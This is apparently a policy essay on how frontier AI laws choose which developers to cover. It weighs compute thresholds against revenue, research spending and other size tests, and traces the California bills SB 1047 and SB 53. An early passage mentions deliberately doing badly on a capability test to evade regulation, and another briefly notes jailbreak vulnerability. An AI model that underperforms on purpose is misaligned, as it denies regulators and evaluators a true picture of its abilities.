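Heim and Koessler knew about most of these problems. They call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because every link between compute and harm is imperfect, but they argue that it is still the best available way to decide which models deserve attention.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate compute before training starts. The estimate should be fairly good, because a large run uses tens of thousands of chips and needs careful planning. A law can therefore require strong security during training, when a thief could already steal the model. Companies that rent out computing power can also verify how much a developer used without seeing its data or the design of its model.

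Compute is also hard to game, at least if methods stay the same. A developer could avoid regulation by deliberately doing badly on a test without making its model any less capable, but cutting training compute would normally make the model worse. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability over time, but they regard this as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because a dangerous model below the threshold is equally dangerous whatever its developer's motives.

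Most importantly, they argue that the threshold should be only an initial filter. A developer whose model crossed it would have to notify the government and examine the model for dangerous capabilities. The results, rather than the operation count, would mostly determine which safeguards the model needs. They compare this to the approach of American environmental regulators, who carry out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration.

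Using the threshold as a first filter is a convincing answer to the worry about covering too many models. If the first duty is light, it places little burden on the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold. The approach works much less well for capable models below the threshold, which never reach the second stage. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but GPT-5 appeared little more than a year after their paper, so that now looks too optimistic.

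Still, a threshold can be useful even if it covers only the first model to reach each new capability. If the most capable models continue to come from the largest training runs, the first model able to help with a biological attack would probably be above the threshold, and its developer would have to study the danger. By the time cheaper models could do the same, governments might have better defenses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits this pattern, since it matched GPT-5 with much less compute but scored about 12 points lower than GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released a day earlier. The argument depends on society using the delay to prepare, and it fails if the leading developers go below the threshold, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.

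### Can better drafting repair a threshold?

Pistillo and Villalobos treat the remaining gaps as loopholes that lawmakers can close. They would count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because they find a statistically significant performance gain of about 2 percent at around that level. They would adjust for distillation as described above. For "model expansion," in which a developer enlarges an existing model instead of starting from scratch, they would allow for a saving of 20 to 76 percent. They would also take inference compute into account.

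Each of these repairs ties the threshold more closely to capability but makes it harder to measure reliably. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings. The range of estimates for model expansion is so wide that the same model could fall on either side of the threshold. Inference compute is the most difficult to include, because a developer can't know before training how much compute customers will use to run the model. Including it would give up some of the early warning that is the best reason to use a compute threshold.

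In the EU, by contrast, exceeding 10^25 operations creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that level if it is capable enough. In principle, this power covers capable models that the threshold misses. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that it probably won't do so in practice, because officials have limited resources and the threshold gives them an easy way to decide where to look.

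Lawmakers can also let an agency change the threshold. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an agency can usually update a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute, though the agency's rule is easier to challenge in court. The California Department of Technology lists the factors the state must consider when it reviews its definitions, including how simple they are and whether a developer can tell before training that they will apply. Those factors favor keeping a plain count of operations, even if a more complicated formula would track capability better.

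Regulators updating a threshold may have reasons to move it in either direction. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while the arrival of smaller developers, or evidence that the models just above it are harmless, is a reason to raise it. Covering R1 would require lowering the American threshold to around 3×10^24 operations. That would also cover Meta's Llama 3-70B, which took 7.9×10^24 operations and scored 17 points lower than R1 on Epoch's index. Raising the threshold would free developers of ordinary models from the rules but also exempt more efficient models.

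A second test can help with one of these failures at a time, depending on how the law combines it with the compute threshold. If the law covers only developers that exceed the threshold *and* are large, it excludes small companies with ordinary models but still doesn't cover capable models below the threshold. To cover those models, the law would have to apply to developers that exceed the threshold *or* meet some other condition, such as a level of spending on AI research.

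## Which measure of size should decide which companies are covered?

A legislature could measure a company's size by its spending on AI research, but also by its total revenue, revenue from AI, spending on computing, valuation, funds raised, or number of users.

The choice matters because a company can grow much faster by one measure than by another. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion, while its spending on computing and infrastructure grew less than fourfold, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports these figures, drawing on the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering.

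A good measure of size meets five tests. It tracks the danger lawmakers worry about, it is known before the dangerous work begins, and outsiders can check it. It also stays fairly steady from year to year, and companies cannot easily change it without changing what they do. The ratings in this table are judgments, and they assume a law aimed at companies that may build unprecedented systems.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Known in advance | Outsiders can verify | Stable | Hard to shift on paper |
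|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | Poorly | No, it lags | Yes, from audited accounts | Usually, but not for fast-growing AI companies | Fairly, if affiliates count |
| AI revenue | Somewhat | No, it lags | Only with difficulty | No | No, companies can bundle products |
| AI research spending | Best of the six | Yes, if plans count | Only with access to the company's books | Fairly | Somewhat, but labels are flexible |
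| Compute spending | Well | Yes, from contracts | Yes, from suppliers' invoices | Fairly, but large purchases distort it | Somewhat, but prices are negotiable |
| Valuation or money raised | Weakly | Yes, often the earliest sign | Money raised, yes; valuation, only at a sale of shares | Valuation is not | Somewhat |
| Number of users | Tracks dependence, not new capabilities | No, only after release | Partly | No | No, "user" is a loose term |

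### Total revenue and the conglomerate problem

Revenue is the easiest figure to check. Companies already count it for auditors, lenders and tax authorities, and most want investors to see a high number, so hiding sales to stay outside a law would work against them. But private companies don't have to publish their accounts, so a regulator would need the power to demand them. OpenAI's audited results for 2025, for example, reached the public only through press reporting, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

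Revenue is only weakly related to risk because it measures what customers already buy, while the danger may come from whatever the company builds next. OpenAI reportedly took in $13.07 billion in 2025 but had costs of $34 billion, so its revenue was a poor measure of the scale of its work. Revenue is a better guide to which companies can afford to comply. A California State Assembly committee analysis gives this as the reason for adding a revenue test to the bill that became SB 53, and mentions the burden on smaller startups.

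A revenue threshold also takes effect late. California's $500 million threshold applies to the revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. A company that passed $500 million in February 2027 would therefore not count as large until January 2028. AI companies can change a lot in eleven months. Anthropic earned more than twice as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*.

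A threshold based on total revenue alone would also cover large companies whose main business isn't AI, which partly explains why Bommasani and colleagues object to generic measures of company size. For example, a retailer with $60 billion in sales and a small team that trains models to predict demand would have to write a plan for preventing AI catastrophes. So would every large bank and airline, and the regulator would have to read all the plans.

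Adding a second test solves this problem. If the law covers only companies that both have high revenue and have trained a frontier model, it doesn't cover the retailer. The second test could instead be a minimum level of spending on AI research, which the umbrella team would never reach. If the retailer later trained a frontier model, the law would rightly cover it, because it would then have both a powerful model and ample money for safety work.

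If the retailer bought a small AI laboratory that had already trained a frontier model, a rule that counts affiliates, like California's, could treat the laboratory as large because of its new parent's sales, even though its model would be no more dangerous than before. This result is slightly odd, but it makes sense if size is meant to measure who can pay for compliance.

Legislators could instead count only revenue from AI. This would make almost no difference for a company such as Anthropic, because nearly all its revenue comes from AI. Conglomerates are the reason to use this measure, but their AI revenue would be hard to calculate. A software company might add an AI assistant to its office programs and raise the price of the whole package, and an advertising company might use AI to choose every advertisement it shows. Neither has an obvious "AI revenue" line in its accounts.

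Sales through resellers also make revenue harder to compare between companies. Anthropic counts the cut that cloud platforms take for reselling its Claude models as a marketing expense, so its revenue includes that money. In the first half of 2026, partner fees and marketing together equaled about 19% of its revenue. A company that reported only what remained after the reseller's cut would look smaller on identical sales.

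### Users, valuation and money raised

The number of users is the best measure of how many people would suffer if a system failed. The EU's AI Act lets officials consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users when they decide whether it poses a systemic risk. But user numbers don't measure the risk from a system that a company hasn't released, and developers of openly available models may not know who uses them. Bommasani and colleagues add that the type of use matters, since a model that helps decide who gets a job or a loan can do more harm than one with a similar number of casual users.

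A threshold based on the number of users would also need to define a user. According to the Hindustan Times article, nearly 12,000 organizations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, but only about 250 spend $10 million or more. If the law is meant to address dependence, those 250 might matter more than a million people who each ask a chatbot one question a month.

Valuation is useful because it reflects what investors expect a company to do, sometimes before it has a product. But those expectations are unstable and hard to observe. Reports of Anthropic's likely value at listing ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left the share price blank. A threshold based on valuation could also release a company from its duties because the stock market had fallen, even though its research had not changed.

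Money raised is a firmer number and gives early warning of what a company could do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. But a developer inside a profitable company such as Google can rely on its parent's earnings instead of investors. Money raised would therefore work better as a reason for a regulator to ask questions than as the trigger for coverage.

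### Spending on research or spending on compute

Research spending is the measure closest to the activity that worries lawmakers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 for training, research and running Claude internally, and only $2.38 billion for serving paying customers. The estimate for training, research and internal use was about five times the previous year's, while revenue rose 14-fold. One very unusual year at one company can't establish that research spending is generally steadier than revenue, but it shows how far the two measures can diverge.

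Compute spending is a narrower measure, and it is easier to verify because the companies that sell computing power have their own records. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A regulator could check the spending reported by a developer like this against its supplier's invoices. It could also use contracts to learn about spending early, since developers may buy capacity well before they use it. Anthropic links the recent rise in its revenue per dollar of compute to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead.

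The disadvantage of using a company's compute bill is that it includes the cost of serving customers. An app company could spend $1 billion a year running other developers' models without training anything. Prices also vary. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and such a supplier could accept a lower price in return for shares. A developer that designs its own chips may also get far more computing per dollar than one that rents. Bommasani and colleagues consider monetary cost difficult to calibrate across developers.

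Counting only the compute that a company uses for research requires dividing a shared pool. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic uses the same computing capacity for everything it does and hasn't published how it divides that capacity. Suppose another company has a compute bill of $1.5 billion and no other research costs. A $1 billion threshold would cover the company if it attributed 70 percent of the bill to research ($1.05 billion), but not if it attributed 60 percent ($900 million). The division matters much less for a company as large as Anthropic, which would exceed the threshold under any plausible method.

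A sensible compromise might use research spending as the trigger but presume that any company with a very large compute bill is covered. The company could rebut this by showing that it used the compute mainly to serve customers. It would then be up to the company to explain how its compute was split between research and serving customers, since only the company knows.

### The sample $1 billion clause

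Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted a sample clause for a law triggered by research spending. It covers any individual or entity that "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on covered AI research and development, or that "plans to spend more than $1 billion in the current calendar year." They offer it only as an illustration, and suggest that lawmakers could change the amount or count only compute.

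The sample clause includes the words "plans to spend" to cover new companies. If a group of well-known researchers founded a laboratory in January 2027, raised $3 billion and budgeted $2 billion for its first year, a rule based only on past spending wouldn't cover the laboratory until January 2028. By then, it could have trained and released a dangerous model. The sample clause would cover the laboratory as soon as it planned the spending.

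The clause also covers a company for a while after its spending falls. A developer that spent $1.2 billion in 2026 and plans to spend $700 million in 2027 remains covered throughout 2027. That seems reasonable, because the models and research secrets it paid for still exist.

But planned spending is harder to verify than actual payments. The clause doesn't specify whether a plan means a budget approved by the board, a forecast for investors or a founder's private intention. A company could also budget $950 million in January and approve another $200 million in November, when most of the year's work was over. Lawmakers could close much of this gap by defining planned spending as the higher of the approved budget and the payments due that year under signed contracts. The one-year limit would be necessary because computing contracts can run for many years. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic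 has committed to roughly $800 billion of future capacity.

Measuring spending by calendar year creates another gap. A company might spend $900 million between July and December 2026, another $900 million between January and June 2027, and very little before or after. It would have spent $1.8 billion in twelve months without exceeding $1 billion in either calendar year. Measuring spending over any twelve consecutive months would solve this. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 federal bill, uses a 36-month period and includes affiliates, according to PolicyRisk.

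The other half of the clause defines covered research. The work must involve developing or training advanced models on extensive and varied data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of making them capable of a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition." The word "foreseeable" is useful because a company can't escape the law simply by denying that aim. The definition also depends on the aim of the research rather than its results, so the law can apply before anyone tests a finished model.

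It clearly excludes some expensive AI work. A company could spend $3 billion on software for driving cars and remain outside the law, because driving isn't a wide range of intellectual tasks. Other cases are much less clear:

- **Internal use.** Anthropic's research costs include its own use of Claude, Tom's Hardware reports. A model that writes code for the next training run is plainly helping with research, but one that drafts emails for the sales department isn't.
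- **Acquisitions.** If a company pays $2 billion for a startup with a promising training method, it has obtained research without doing any. The clause doesn't settle whether the purchase price counts.
- **Safety work.** Testing a model for dangerous abilities is arguably part of developing it. If that spending counts, a company just below the threshold has a small reason to do less of it.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text from Rep. Trahan's office, expressly includes security and evaluation in its definition. That makes clear that safety work counts, but it leaves companies with an incentive to spend less on safety to stay below the threshold. Excluding safety costs would remove that incentive but give companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety research. Including them is probably the better option, because few companies are likely to be so close to a $1 billion threshold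 that their safety budget would determine whether they are covered.

### What counts as spending in the accounts

Even when everyone agrees that something is research, different accounting rules can assign its cost to different years. American rules generally require a company to record research and development as an expense in the year it does the work, with exceptions for some software. Companies in Europe and many other places use international rules, which treat research similarly. But these rules require companies to record development costs as an asset once a project meets several conditions, including technical feasibility and probable future benefits. The company then spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the result.

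How a company accounts for its research and development spending could decide whether it is covered. Suppose a developer spends $1.5 billion on research and development in one year. If it records the full amount as an immediate expense, it exceeds a $1 billion threshold. If $800 million instead qualifies as an asset whose cost is spread evenly over four years, only $200 million of that amount appears as an expense in the first year. With the other $700 million, the total is $900 million, which is below the threshold.

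Chips and data centers can have an even larger effect. A company that buys $3 billion of chips for research and expects them to last five years would normally record an expense of $600 million a year, so it would never exceed $1 billion by that measure.

Tax rules can give yet another figure for research spending. LegisLetter's *H.R. 1990* describes a 2025 tax bill that would let companies deduct research costs immediately or spread them over at least 60 months. A company that spread $2 billion in research costs over five years would deduct $400 million a year, so a law that relied on tax returns could fail to cover it.

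Ball and Ramakrishnan's word "spent" most naturally means money that the company has paid, but a company near the threshold could argue for whichever accounting figure was lowest. The more carefully worded FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred" whether the company expenses, capitalizes, deducts or amortizes them, so the full $3 billion for the chips would count immediately. Someone would still have to decide how much of a purchase to attribute to AI development when the same chips also serve customers.

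Lawmakers should also not use a company's losses to estimate its spending. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. The notes became more valuable mainly because Anthropic did. Its operating loss, which better reflects the cost of running the business, was $693 million.

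### Combining tests with "and" or "or"

A law that uses more than one test must specify whether a company has to meet all of them ("and") or at least one ("or"). Requiring all of them makes the law narrower. Four invented companies show how much this choice affects which companies are covered.

| Company | Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple, an established AI developer | $8 billion | $5 billion | 8×10^26 operations |
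| Larch, a retailer | $60 billion | $50 million | 10^22 operations |
| Rowan, a startup | $20 million | $300 million | 2×10^26 operations |
| Willow, a well-funded laboratory | $80 million | $2 billion | 6×10^25 operations |

Suppose the revenue test is $500 million, the research spending test is $1 billion and the compute test is 10^26 operations. Maple passes all three. Larch passes only the revenue test, Rowan only the compute test and Willow only the research spending test.

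| Rule | Maple | Larch | Rowan | Willow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue alone | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Compute *and* revenue | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Compute *or* revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Compute *or* research spending | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| (Compute *and* revenue) *or* research spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
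| Compute *and* (revenue *or* research spending) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

California applies its heavier duties only to companies that exceed both a compute and a revenue threshold. This exempts Larch and Rowan, but also Willow, which may be doing the most ambitious research of the four. Willow is a plausible case, since some real laboratories have raised billions of dollars before earning significant revenue.

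Replacing "and" with "or" in California's formula would bring back the conglomerate problem, because Larch would be covered for its sales alone. Willow would still not be covered. An "or" is useful only if the added test identifies companies that matter, and research spending identifies them much better than revenue does.

For these four companies, the most attractive formula keeps California's combination and adds research spending as a separate way to qualify. It covers Maple and Willow but not the retailer or the startup. The drafting has to be precise, because if the brackets move, as in the last row of the table, Willow must also pass the compute test and the research spending route no longer covers it.

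Leaving Rowan out entirely might also be a mistake, because it has trained a larger model than Willow. A legislature can avoid that by using different formulas for different duties. It might require every company that passes the compute test to publish a short report on each frontier model, but require outside inspections only of Maple and Willow, which can afford them.

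## How did California's trigger change between SB 1047 and SB 53?

California adopted its combination of a compute test and a revenue test after two bills, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047's trigger depended only on the model, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53 kept the compute threshold but added a test of the company's size, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. As the trigger moved toward the company, however, amendments narrowed the duties from all of a company's general-purpose models to its largest ones.

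### SB 1047's tests of the model

SB 1047 began with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A later version also required that the training cost more than $100 million. The trigger did not depend on the developer's finances, so a startup with no sales that spent $150 million of its investors' money on one large training run would have had the same duties as Google.

SB 1047's $100 million cost test was probably harder to meet than its 10^26-operation test. At the price Heim and Koessler used in 2024, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4×10^26 operations to reach $100 million. If computing kept getting cheaper at the rate they cite, $100 million would buy about 3.8×10^26 operations by 2027. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, so a new model trained with as many operations as Grok 3 would then have fallen outside the bill.

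The bill's final text set lower thresholds for fine-tuning. A developer that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have taken on the duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A hospital that spent $200,000 adapting a covered model to its medical notes would have stayed well below both thresholds.

SB 1047's duties also concerned the model. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (July 2025), a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before starting to train it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and the bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The fines depended on the model as well. A first offense could cost up to 10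 percent of what the developer had spent on computing to train it, and a repeat offense up to 30 percent. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum first fine would have been $10 million, regardless of the developer's revenue.

### The governor's objection to size

According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organizations registered their opposition to the bill. In his veto message, Newsom argued mainly against regulating models by size. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous." He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

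Neither objection supports looking at a company's revenue. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the law should test what models can do, and if the danger lies in how people use them, it should regulate uses. SB 53 does neither. It still covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Newsom's warning about smaller models applies to the law he signed as much as to the bill he vetoed. The main difference is that SB 53 requires much less. Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't specify what they must do about it, so mistakes in its coverage do less harm.

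Some later evidence supports the warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that DeepSeek's models fell below California's threshold even though federal testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But these were general-purpose models whose developer had used compute efficiently, not the small, specialized models Newsom described, and weak safeguards are a different problem from dangerous abilities.

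After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to study the question. In the group's June 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues advised against using compute as the only test. They pointed to the EU's AI Act, under which a scientific panel can alert officials to a risky model below the compute threshold. They also advised lawmakers to provide a way to update the metric's value or replace the metric altogether. Early drafts of SB 53 followed this advice more fully than the final law did.

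### SB 53 in July 2025

When SB 53 reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July, its trigger was simpler than SB 1047's. The bill applied to any "large developer," defined as anyone who had trained, or started to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The definition didn't consider the company's size, so the word "large" was slightly misleading.

At its July 16 hearing, the committee proposed that a large developer must also have more than $100 million in annual gross revenue, and Wiener agreed. The committee noted that Anthropic had mentioned this figure in its own proposal for transparency rules, published nine days before the hearing. The figure therefore came from a company that the bill would regulate.

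The committee gave two reasons for adding a revenue test, and only the first is convincing. It wanted to spare small startups, and revenue is a reasonable measure for that. It also presented the test as an answer to the working group's finding that compute alone is an imperfect basis for deciding whom to cover. But because developers must meet both tests, adding one for revenue can't extend coverage to a capable model trained with less compute than the threshold. The committee's discussion of the amendment also left out the working group's objection to generic company-level thresholds.

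### What changed by September

The bill left the Assembly's appropriations committee with amendments on August 29, and Wiener amended it again on September 5. By then the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The new text also had two tiers, according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Anyone who trained a model above the compute threshold was a "frontier developer" with basic duties, and those who also exceeded the revenue threshold were "large frontier developers" with heavier ones.

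The change did more than narrow the bill. Suppose three companies each spend $140 million to train one model with 2×10^26 operations, and differ only in revenue.

| Version | $50 million in revenue | $300 million in revenue | $2 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| SB 53, before the July hearing | All duties | All duties | All duties |
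| SB 53, with the July amendments | No duties | All duties | All duties |
| SB 53, September text | Basic duties | Basic duties | All duties |

The smallest company gained an exemption in July and lost part of it in September. The company with $300 million in revenue benefited most from the final change. The increase made no practical difference to the best-known developers, whose revenue was in the billions, according to the Public Press.

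Two other amendments mattered more for the idea of regulating companies. The first narrowed which models the duties covered. In the July text, a single training run above 10^26 operations made a developer subject to the bill, but its duties extended to its foundation models generally. It had to publish a report on each new one it released. If it excluded some models from its safety protocol because they posed no material risk, it had to explain how it chose them. The September text removed foundation models below the compute threshold from these duties.

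For example, GPT-5 probably fell below the threshold after GPT-4.5 had exceeded it. The July text would have required a company in OpenAI's position to report on GPT-5 because it had built GPT-4.5, but the September text does not. In this respect, the July text was closer to entity-based regulation than the adopted law, although its original trigger ignored the company's size.

The other amendment changed who could revise the trigger. The July text let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, first by January 1, 2027, and then every year. The committee expected that a new definition might draw on a model's capabilities or a company's "monetary resources," so the Attorney General could perhaps have adopted a test of research spending without a new statute. But if smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic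 risk, the Attorney General could only propose a solution to the legislature. The September text removed the Attorney General's power to make regulations and assigned the California Department of Technology to advise the legislature instead.

### Who asked for the changes?

The record of where the changes came from is fairly clear for July and poor for September. The committee described the July revenue test as its own amendment, made with Wiener's agreement. In September, it listed the $500 million threshold, the removal of smaller foundation models and the loss of the Attorney General's power among changes made to "address opposition concerns," but didn't match any of them to a particular opponent. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet,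 a technology trade group, opposed it unless Wiener amended it.

Wiener's communications director told the Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The director also said that Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his office declined to say who had asked for specific edits.

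Nobody has publicly taken credit for the $500 million figure. It would be reasonable to infer that industry pressure produced it, but the evidence doesn't show which company or group proposed it, or whether the governor's office made it a condition of signing. In December, the San Francisco Public Press reported that the Senate Rules Committee had answered a request for legislative records by releasing letters that companies and organizations had sent to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. The committee cited an exemption that allowed but did not require it to withhold them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the whistleblower provisions.

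### The duties in the final law

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 on September 12, and the Senate passed it by 29 to 8 the next day. This table separates who must comply with each duty from what the duty concerns.

| Duty | Who must comply | What the duty attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report, including intended uses and restrictions, when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers | The model |
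| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | All frontier developers | The model |
| Alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | The model |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All frontier developers | Both |
| Not retaliate against safety staff who report certain dangers or violations | All frontier developers | The company |
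| Inform those staff of their rights | All frontier developers | The company |
| Explain any redactions in published documents and keep the full text for five years | All frontier developers | The company |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large only | The company, in its handling of frontier models |
| Review the framework every year, and publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Large only | The company |
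| Add summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement to each model's report | Large only | The model |
| Send the state regular summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large only | The company, in its use of frontier models |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Large only | The company |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for concerns, with monthly updates | Large only | The company |

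According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), all frontier developers must provide an internal reporting channel, whereas the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says only large ones must. The committee's account is more likely to be right because it describes the bill clause by clause.

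The basic report requires only the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. The company doesn't have to disclose whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities. If it already publishes the required information in a model card, the document that usually accompanies a release, it doesn't have to write anything new.

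A large developer has to explain much more. Its framework must cover how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions follow, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it ensures that staff follow the plan. Most of this is about the organization, but the framework only has to apply to the company's frontier models.

### Penalties apply only to large developers

The tiers also differ in their penalties. According to the National Law Review, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its compliance or fails to report an incident. Only large frontier developers face these penalties. The Attorney General brings the case, and private citizens can't sue over these failures.

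A smaller frontier developer therefore has duties, but the law provides few means of enforcing them. Suppose a startup with $20 million in revenue trains a model above the threshold, loses control of it in a way that injures someone, and never tells the state. The startup has broken the same reporting rule that binds Google, but SB 53's civil penalty doesn't apply to it. An employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could still sue, because the whistleblower provisions cover every frontier developer and include a private right of action.

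The revenue test determines both which companies must write a framework and which companies the state can fine under the act.

The fine, by contrast, has little to do with the company's size. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that the maximum penalty for an incident that killed or injured 50 people would be $20,000 a person. Separate violations can add up, and publicity might worry a large developer more than the fine would, but a penalty based on a share of revenue would have fitted the two-tier design better.

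### How far is SB 53 entity-based?

SB 53 is best described as a model-based law with a company-size test for its heavier duties and its fines. It doesn't apply to a company that has never started a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations, however much that company earns or spends on AI research.

Under SB 53, a developer is covered from the start of training if it intends to use enough compute, so a company that plans a run of 2×10^26 operations is a frontier developer on the first day. The definition has no provision for ending that status, so a developer remains covered even if all its later models are small.

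The revenue gate, by contrast, depends on the developer's revenue in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer with revenue of $600 million in 2026 and $450 million in 2027 would count as large throughout 2027 and return to the basic tier in 2028, even if its models and research secrets were just as dangerous as before.

The law's duties focus more on the company than its trigger does, since they cover internal governance, whistleblowers and the company's own use of its models. The legislature could move further in this direction by restoring the July language on foundation models, which would again require every developer that had trained one frontier model to report on its other foundation models.

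### Which companies does it cover now?

In September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press named five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. A month later, the Carnegie Endowment cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI, but it expected other major developers to cross it soon.

Epoch AI's estimates support the cautious version and contradict the claim that no model has passed 10^26 operations. Epoch's published lists put four models above the threshold, from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI is the clearest case. The estimates for the other two companies are less certain, but OpenAI very likely crossed the threshold and Anthropic probably did. None of the four models is from Google or Meta, but both could easily have crossed the threshold without outsiders being able to confirm it.

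The revenue test is easier to apply to these five developers than the compute test. Duties in 2026 depend on revenue in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both well above $500 million and Google and Meta were many times above it. For xAI, its affiliates' sales also count. The main uncertainty is therefore compute, which only the developers and their suppliers can measure well. A few smaller frontier developers may also be in the basic tier, but no public register lists them.

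### The yearly review of the definitions

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year afterward, on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." The department must consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider thresholds in federal and international rules. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the department may recommend criteria beyond compute and revenue, such as a model's capabilities. This authority appears broad enough to include a test of research spending.

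The department can only advise. If it recommended a change on January 1, 2027, the legislature would still have to pass a bill and the governor sign it. Unless lawmakers treated the bill as urgent, a change passed in September 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The Attorney General might have acted faster. SB 53's September amendment gave elected lawmakers control over who has to comply, but it also made an outdated trigger harder to fix.

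In November 2026, shortly before the first review was due, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law (Ziosi, 2026). Scott Singer led its writing group, which included Cuéllar, one of the leaders of the 2025 working group. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the main proposal for a company trigger, was an adviser. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic and Ball to OpenAI, both of which the law probably covers.

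Ziosi and her co-authors advise California to treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early design decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They list it alongside the level of detail in companies' frameworks and the handling of incident reports. In their summary, they call for stronger independent evaluation, enough information for the government about serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that might automate AI research, but they don't propose a new number for either threshold. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and on that view its trigger should change as the evidence comes in.

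Newsom has already proposed much heavier duties. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations he released on November 18, 2026. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The article describes the standards as applying to "all AI companies," which would be far broader than SB 53 if the legislature took the phrase literally.

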